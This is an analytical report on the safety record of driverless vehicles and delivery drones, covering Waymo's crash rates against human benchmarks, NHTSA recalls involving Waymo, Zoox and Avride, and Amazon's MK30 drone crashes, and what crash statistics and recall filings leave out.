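IIHS also compared crashes that a person would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. This comparison is less certain because IIHS had to judge which crashes people would have reported. It counted only 22% of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles. If it had counted twice as many of Waymo's crashes, the reduction would have been 37% instead of 68%.

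Waymo's results varied a lot by city in the IIHS study. Its rate of reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. A company planning to enter a new city should therefore be careful about quoting the average.

### Objections to the benchmark

Critics rightly say that the human average includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo's reductions by crash type suggest that its lead doesn't mainly come from automatic emergency braking, contrary to an argument reported in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Emergency braking mostly prevents a car from running into the vehicle ahead, yet Waymo's smallest reduction in injury crashes is in this type, and its largest reductions include crashes at intersections. Newer cars don't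 explain the difference either. Waymo cites a study it carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than for models from 2018 to 2021.

Comparing Waymo with sober, attentive drivers is harder because nobody records how many miles they drive. The benchmark also corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police, and this share may differ between cities. San Francisco adds further doubt because its human injury-crash rate is more than three times that of Phoenix, and it accounts for over half of the 1,023 expected crashes. The table uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions to show how much these doubts could matter.

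| Assumption | Expected human injury crashes | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 1,023 | 82% |
| Human drivers report every injury crash | 696 | 74% |
| The San Francisco benchmark is twice too high | 747 | 76% |
| Careful drivers crash half as often as the average | 512 | 64% |
| All three together | 254 | 28% |

Waymo's cars do better even in the last row, so only a very large error in the benchmark would reverse the conclusion about injuries on these streets. But a 28% reduction would be a much weaker reason to expand quickly than an 82% reduction.

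Some comparisons make Waymo look worse than it is. Infobae reports that its cars had 797 crashes in six months, according to federal records, but the federal reporting order counts any physical contact with another vehicle, a person or property. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Another common mistake is to compare the number of Waymo vehicles in crashes with the number of human crashes. A human crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so the human rate must also count vehicles. In 2022, American drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles.

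Other gaps are harder to correct. If a Waymo car stops abruptly and the driver behind swerves into a third vehicle, Waymo leaves the crash out of its comparison because nothing touched its own car. Police records also leave out human-driven cars that weren't touched, but the published rates won't show whether driverless cars provoke such crashes more often. The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow.

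The average also combines many software versions, but a safety board needs to know about the latest one. According to Infobae, Waymo added 50 million miles between its last two updates of these figures. At the average rate so far, the expected number of serious-injury crashes over that distance is about 0.5. If a new release tripled that rate, the expected number would still be only one or two, too few to distinguish from bad luck.

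No comparable crash rates exist for other American driverless fleets. IIHS could calculate Waymo's only because the company voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. Other operators must report their crashes but not their mileage, so the public evidence about Zoox and Avride, two smaller robotaxi companies, consists mostly of individual incidents.

### Flooded roads and roadworks

American manufacturers must file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) when they find a safety defect. For a driverless fleet, the remedy is usually a software update, which the company may already have installed. A recall covers every vehicle with the affected software, so its size is a poor measure of how often the fault occurred.

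| Hazard | Recall decided | Vehicles | Known events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses (Waymo) | December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations |
| Flooded higher-speed roads (Waymo) | April 2026 | 3,791 | 1 in the filing |
| Freeway roadworks (Waymo) | June 2026 | 3,871 | At least 13 |
| Heavy smoke (Zoox) | July 2026 | 105 | 1 |
| Unsafe sideways moves (Avride) | August 2026 | 223 | Some of 21 incidents under investigation |

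On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The car responded wrongly to a hazard it had detected, although it may also have misjudged the depth. A better detection score would not have prevented this. A closed-loop test could have revealed the problem without realistic images of water, by giving the planner a correctly detected flood at different speeds and checking whether the car stopped.

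Stopping for all standing water would cause too many unnecessary stops. If a car meets 500 shallow puddles for every deep flood, it would make 500 unnecessary stops on fast roads to avoid one flood. The team therefore also needs recordings of water with measured depths to test how well the car can tell puddles from floods.

Waymo's interim remedy used weather limits and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This can work only if the company identifies such a road before the car reaches it. Waymo later suspended service in several cities, which suggests that these limits were not enough by themselves. The permanent remedy was still under development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for four years before this event.

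The roadworks recall involved both perception and planning. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned freeway roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to a failure to recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between lane-closure cones into active roadworks. They had failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

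Scoring closure signs separately from other signs in a test set could have exposed the Phoenix problem, as could checking the cars' routes against the road authority's planned closures. The Bay Area failure may have required a line of cones and another hazard at the same time, in which case testing each separately would not have revealed it. That second failure is also a reason for caution when a company fixes the first known cause of a danger that may have others.

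Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The update improves recognition of roadworks, gives them higher priority, and slows the car when the software detects that the car may be in roadworks. Slowing the car is probably the most valuable change, because it limits the harm if recognition fails again.

The 13 events provide less evidence than 13 independent failures would. Five of them happened in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another, probably because cars with the same software encountered similar closures. For the same reason, a fleet can repeat a mistake many times before anyone finds the cause.

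### Smoke, and a person on the ground

Zoox's recall is closer to a plain perception failure. On 20 June 2026, one of its unoccupied vehicles drove into a fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and had no cones marking it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the vehicle then braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, before reversing with guidance from a remote employee. Nobody was hurt, and Zoox found no similar event in its records.

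The company could have tested this with artificial smoke on a closed track. It should have varied the density and put people and fire hoses behind the smoke, since a vehicle might detect the cloud and still not recognise the emergency. Fog tests would be a poor substitute, because fog usually covers a wide area, while a fire produces a dense local cloud.

Zoox released updated software on 15 July, but a few weeks without another event would be weak evidence that it worked. The affected software had been on the road for about two months when the event happened. If such events occurred once every two months on average, the fleet would need about six months without another to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen. This also assumes that the fleet drives as much as before and encounters as many fires. Repeated track tests could show much sooner whether the update worked.

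Driverless vehicles can also cause harm without colliding with anything. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the top American vehicle safety official had seen a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. A vehicle that delays a fire engine, for example, can contribute to a death that no crash rate would include.

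An earlier Zoox recall involved an even simpler blind spot. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037*, a Zoox vehicle moving at less than 0.5 m/s might not detect a person lying in certain places right next to it. A tester could look for this fault by laying a dummy at many points around the vehicle and recording where the sensors miss it. Benchmark recordings would rarely contain such a case, because people seldom lie beside a moving car.

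### Avride's crashes with a person at the wheel

In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 Avride crashes in Dallas and Austin that human supervisors in the driver's seat did not prevent. One person reportedly suffered a minor injury. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026), which opened the investigation, describes videos of cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead and hitting stationary objects.

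These crashes are hard to classify from the public record. KERA News' *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (2026) mentions a collision with the door of a parked truck and another with a dumpster. The software may have missed the truck's open door, treated the truck as a closed box, or detected the door correctly but left too little room. Each failure would need a different remedy. Avride, unlike outsiders, could find out which occurred by comparing its recorded detections with the videos.

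According to KERA News, only one of the crash reports mentions an attempt by the operator to intervene. The other operators may still have been attentive. Avride says in its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (NHTSA, 2026), that some sideways manoeuvres came with too little warning for the operator to prevent a collision. If a car moves sideways at 1 m/s towards another car 1 m away, the operator has one second to respond, so even a fully attentive operator who needs 1.5 s will be too late.

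Before putting passengers in the cars, the company could have measured this directly by making a test car begin unsafe lane changes beside a soft dummy vehicle at unpredictable moments and counting how often operators prevented contact. If they had succeeded only half the time, the company could not have claimed in its safety case that supervision prevents nearly all crashes of this type.

Avride says it resolved the problem with sideways moves through three updates, the last of which reached the whole fleet on 27 April. It is also adding a collision warning for operators. The filing describes 21 incidents between December 2025 and April 2026, five more than NHTSA's opening document. Avride was releasing the updates during the same period, so without dates, software versions and mileage for each incident, outsiders cannot tell how much each update helped. The recall concerns only sideways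 moves, so it does not explain why cars struck stationary objects.

### School buses before and after the fix

Waymo's school-bus problem shows most clearly why a remedy needs testing in the field. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm to let children on or off. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for such a bus, then continued before the bus retracted its arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a 20 August release that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions.

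Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software sometimes wrongly classified a waiting car as blocking a school bus, and a planning rule then made the car drive off, which was dangerous. A test of the detector would have missed this error because the software did detect the bus.

A regression test with school buses could have found the fault, but only if it continued after the car stopped, until the bus switched off its lights. Running the new software alongside the older version, without letting it control the car, might also have revealed the problem, because the new software would have planned to leave while the older version kept waiting.

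Waymo's monitoring showed that its cars were illegally passing school buses more often, and its engineers identified the cause in October. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had made the updates. Topka's email in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) shows that the district had by then documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school.

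On 12 January 2026, six vehicles passed the same stopped bus in Austin, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). There was no crash, but the fleet had already received the recall update meant to prevent this. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into the remedy because most of the incidents identified during its first investigation had happened after 17 November 2025.

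That finding shows that the remedy was incomplete, but not that it was useless. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the correction, while schools were open for about nine months between the correction and the query. If the cars illegally passed ten buses a month before the correction, and the correction prevented three-quarters of these incidents, there would be about 20 incidents before it and 22 or 23 after it. A growing fleet and closer attention from the school district would raise the later count further.

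To test Waymo's claim that it does better than human drivers, an investigator needs to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered. Twenty illegal passes in 2,000 encounters would be a rate of 1%, but twenty in 200,000 would be 0.01%. Waymo's cars record their surroundings, so the company could probably count the encounters and let an independent reviewer check a sample.

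The absence of collisions is only weak evidence that the cars are safe around school buses. By the 3/n rule, 19 illegal passes without a collision are consistent with a collision risk of up to about 15% per pass, if the passes are independent. The true risk is surely much lower, since the cars can still detect and avoid pedestrians, but the incident count alone isn't enough to show that.

Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* mentions a separate case in which a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough, given that it was near an elementary school at drop-off time. Testing the detector can't settle this, because a car can detect a child as soon as the child becomes visible and still be going too fast to stop.

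### Drones that shut down in the air

An error about a machine's own position can be as dangerous as a missed obstacle. On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other during test flights in Oregon. According to DroneDJ (2025), both fell from more than 200 feet (60 m) after their propellers stopped because the drones wrongly registered that they had landed. The NTSB found that the probable cause of one crash was an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of power in flight (finding reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*).

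Accounts conflict over what triggered the error. Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes* describes a Bloomberg report that blamed rain and a software update that had made the lidar more sensitive. Amazon called the media coverage misleading. Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. The software update is therefore much better established as a cause than the weather. The faulty reading may not have come from a trained network, but the rest of the drone had to act on it just as a car acts on a detection.

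Bloomberg also reported that Amazon had removed the switches that earlier models used to physically confirm a landing. Such switches are useful because they do not depend on lidar. A simpler software check might also have helped. An object takes about 3.5 s to fall 60 m, so if the measured altitude drops from 60 m to zero faster than that, the software should reject the reading and keep the motors running. Engineers can test this on the ground by feeding false altitudes into the flight computer.

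NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes a similar error in 2019 on the Aurora PAV, a prototype aircraft unrelated to Aurora's trucks. Its vibrations exceeded the measurements engineers had used to set a threshold for detecting the ground, and the autopilot switched to ground mode and reduced the rotor speed while the aircraft was still in the air. A team designing an automatic shutdown could have used this accident as a test case five years before the Oregon crashes.

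Amazon's crashes happened in tests and injured no one. The company later said that using several sensor inputs had eliminated the possibility of a wrong lidar reading causing an accident, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). That is a very strong claim for any combination of sensors, and outsiders can't judge whether the inputs share a weakness because Amazon's spokesperson declined to explain how the altitude system works. The Federal Aviation Administration approved the changes, but their effect on the failure rate in operation is not yet known.

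### A good average with a dangerous exception

A fleet's overall injury rate combines injuries from every hazard, so good results on common hazards can hide a complete failure on a rare one. Suppose a car meets an impassable flood once every five million miles, always drives in, and injures someone one time in ten. That adds 0.02 injury crashes per million miles, too few to notice in Waymo's measured rate of 0.67, which has a 95% interval of about 0.58 to 0.78.

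In 271 million miles, such a fleet would drive into about 54 floods. It would still have about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, because most of the total comes from other situations. Intersections alone account for 389 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided relative to the benchmark. Good performance at intersections is a real benefit, but it provides no evidence about how the cars handle deep water.

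The published crash rate excludes some of the recalled behaviour. Waymo knows of no collisions caused by the school-bus fault, so those incidents are not in the crash count. The roadworks recall concerns freeways, which the comparison leaves out. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae that company dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures and traffic jams. This is a fair criticism of how people use the averages, but it does not invalidate the injury reductions.

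A fleet can cause far fewer injuries overall and still be more dangerous to one group. A city could therefore reasonably ban such a fleet from operating near schools until the company has fixed the school-bus problem.

### What recall records leave out

Recalls reveal only the problems that someone notices, reports and judges serious enough. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known school-bus event, but NHTSA opened the first investigation because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's recall filing listed 12 citations, while the school district had documented 19 incidents. Both numbers could be right, since an illegal pass doesn't always lead to a citation. A city where nobody monitors school buses for illegal passes could have just as many incidents and report none.

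The federal crash order doesn't fill this gap, because a car that enters a flood or passes a school bus without hitting anything may have no crash to report. The crash data also change with the reporting form. NHTSA removed the postcode in June 2025 and restored it that September, which makes the crashes in between harder to match to neighbourhoods.

Recall counts are a poor way to compare companies. Zoox recalled its fleet after one smoke incident, but a less careful company might have dismissed the same event, recorded no defect, and looked better as a result. Companies that drive more would also look worse unless the counts were adjusted for mileage.

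The filings are often too vague for engineers elsewhere to learn much from them. Waymo left the form's cause field blank in its flood and roadworks filings. "Failing to recognize the construction zone" could mean that the detector missed the cones, that it found them but did not connect them into a closed lane, or that an outdated map overrode it. Another developer would need to know which, because each requires a different test.

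A useful public record would include the number of encounters with each known hazard, the number the vehicle handled wrongly, and the software version. Regulators could ask for these figures every month for encounters with school buses, along with a random sample of videos for an independent reviewer. They could see whether the error rate fell after an update without waiting for a child to be hurt.
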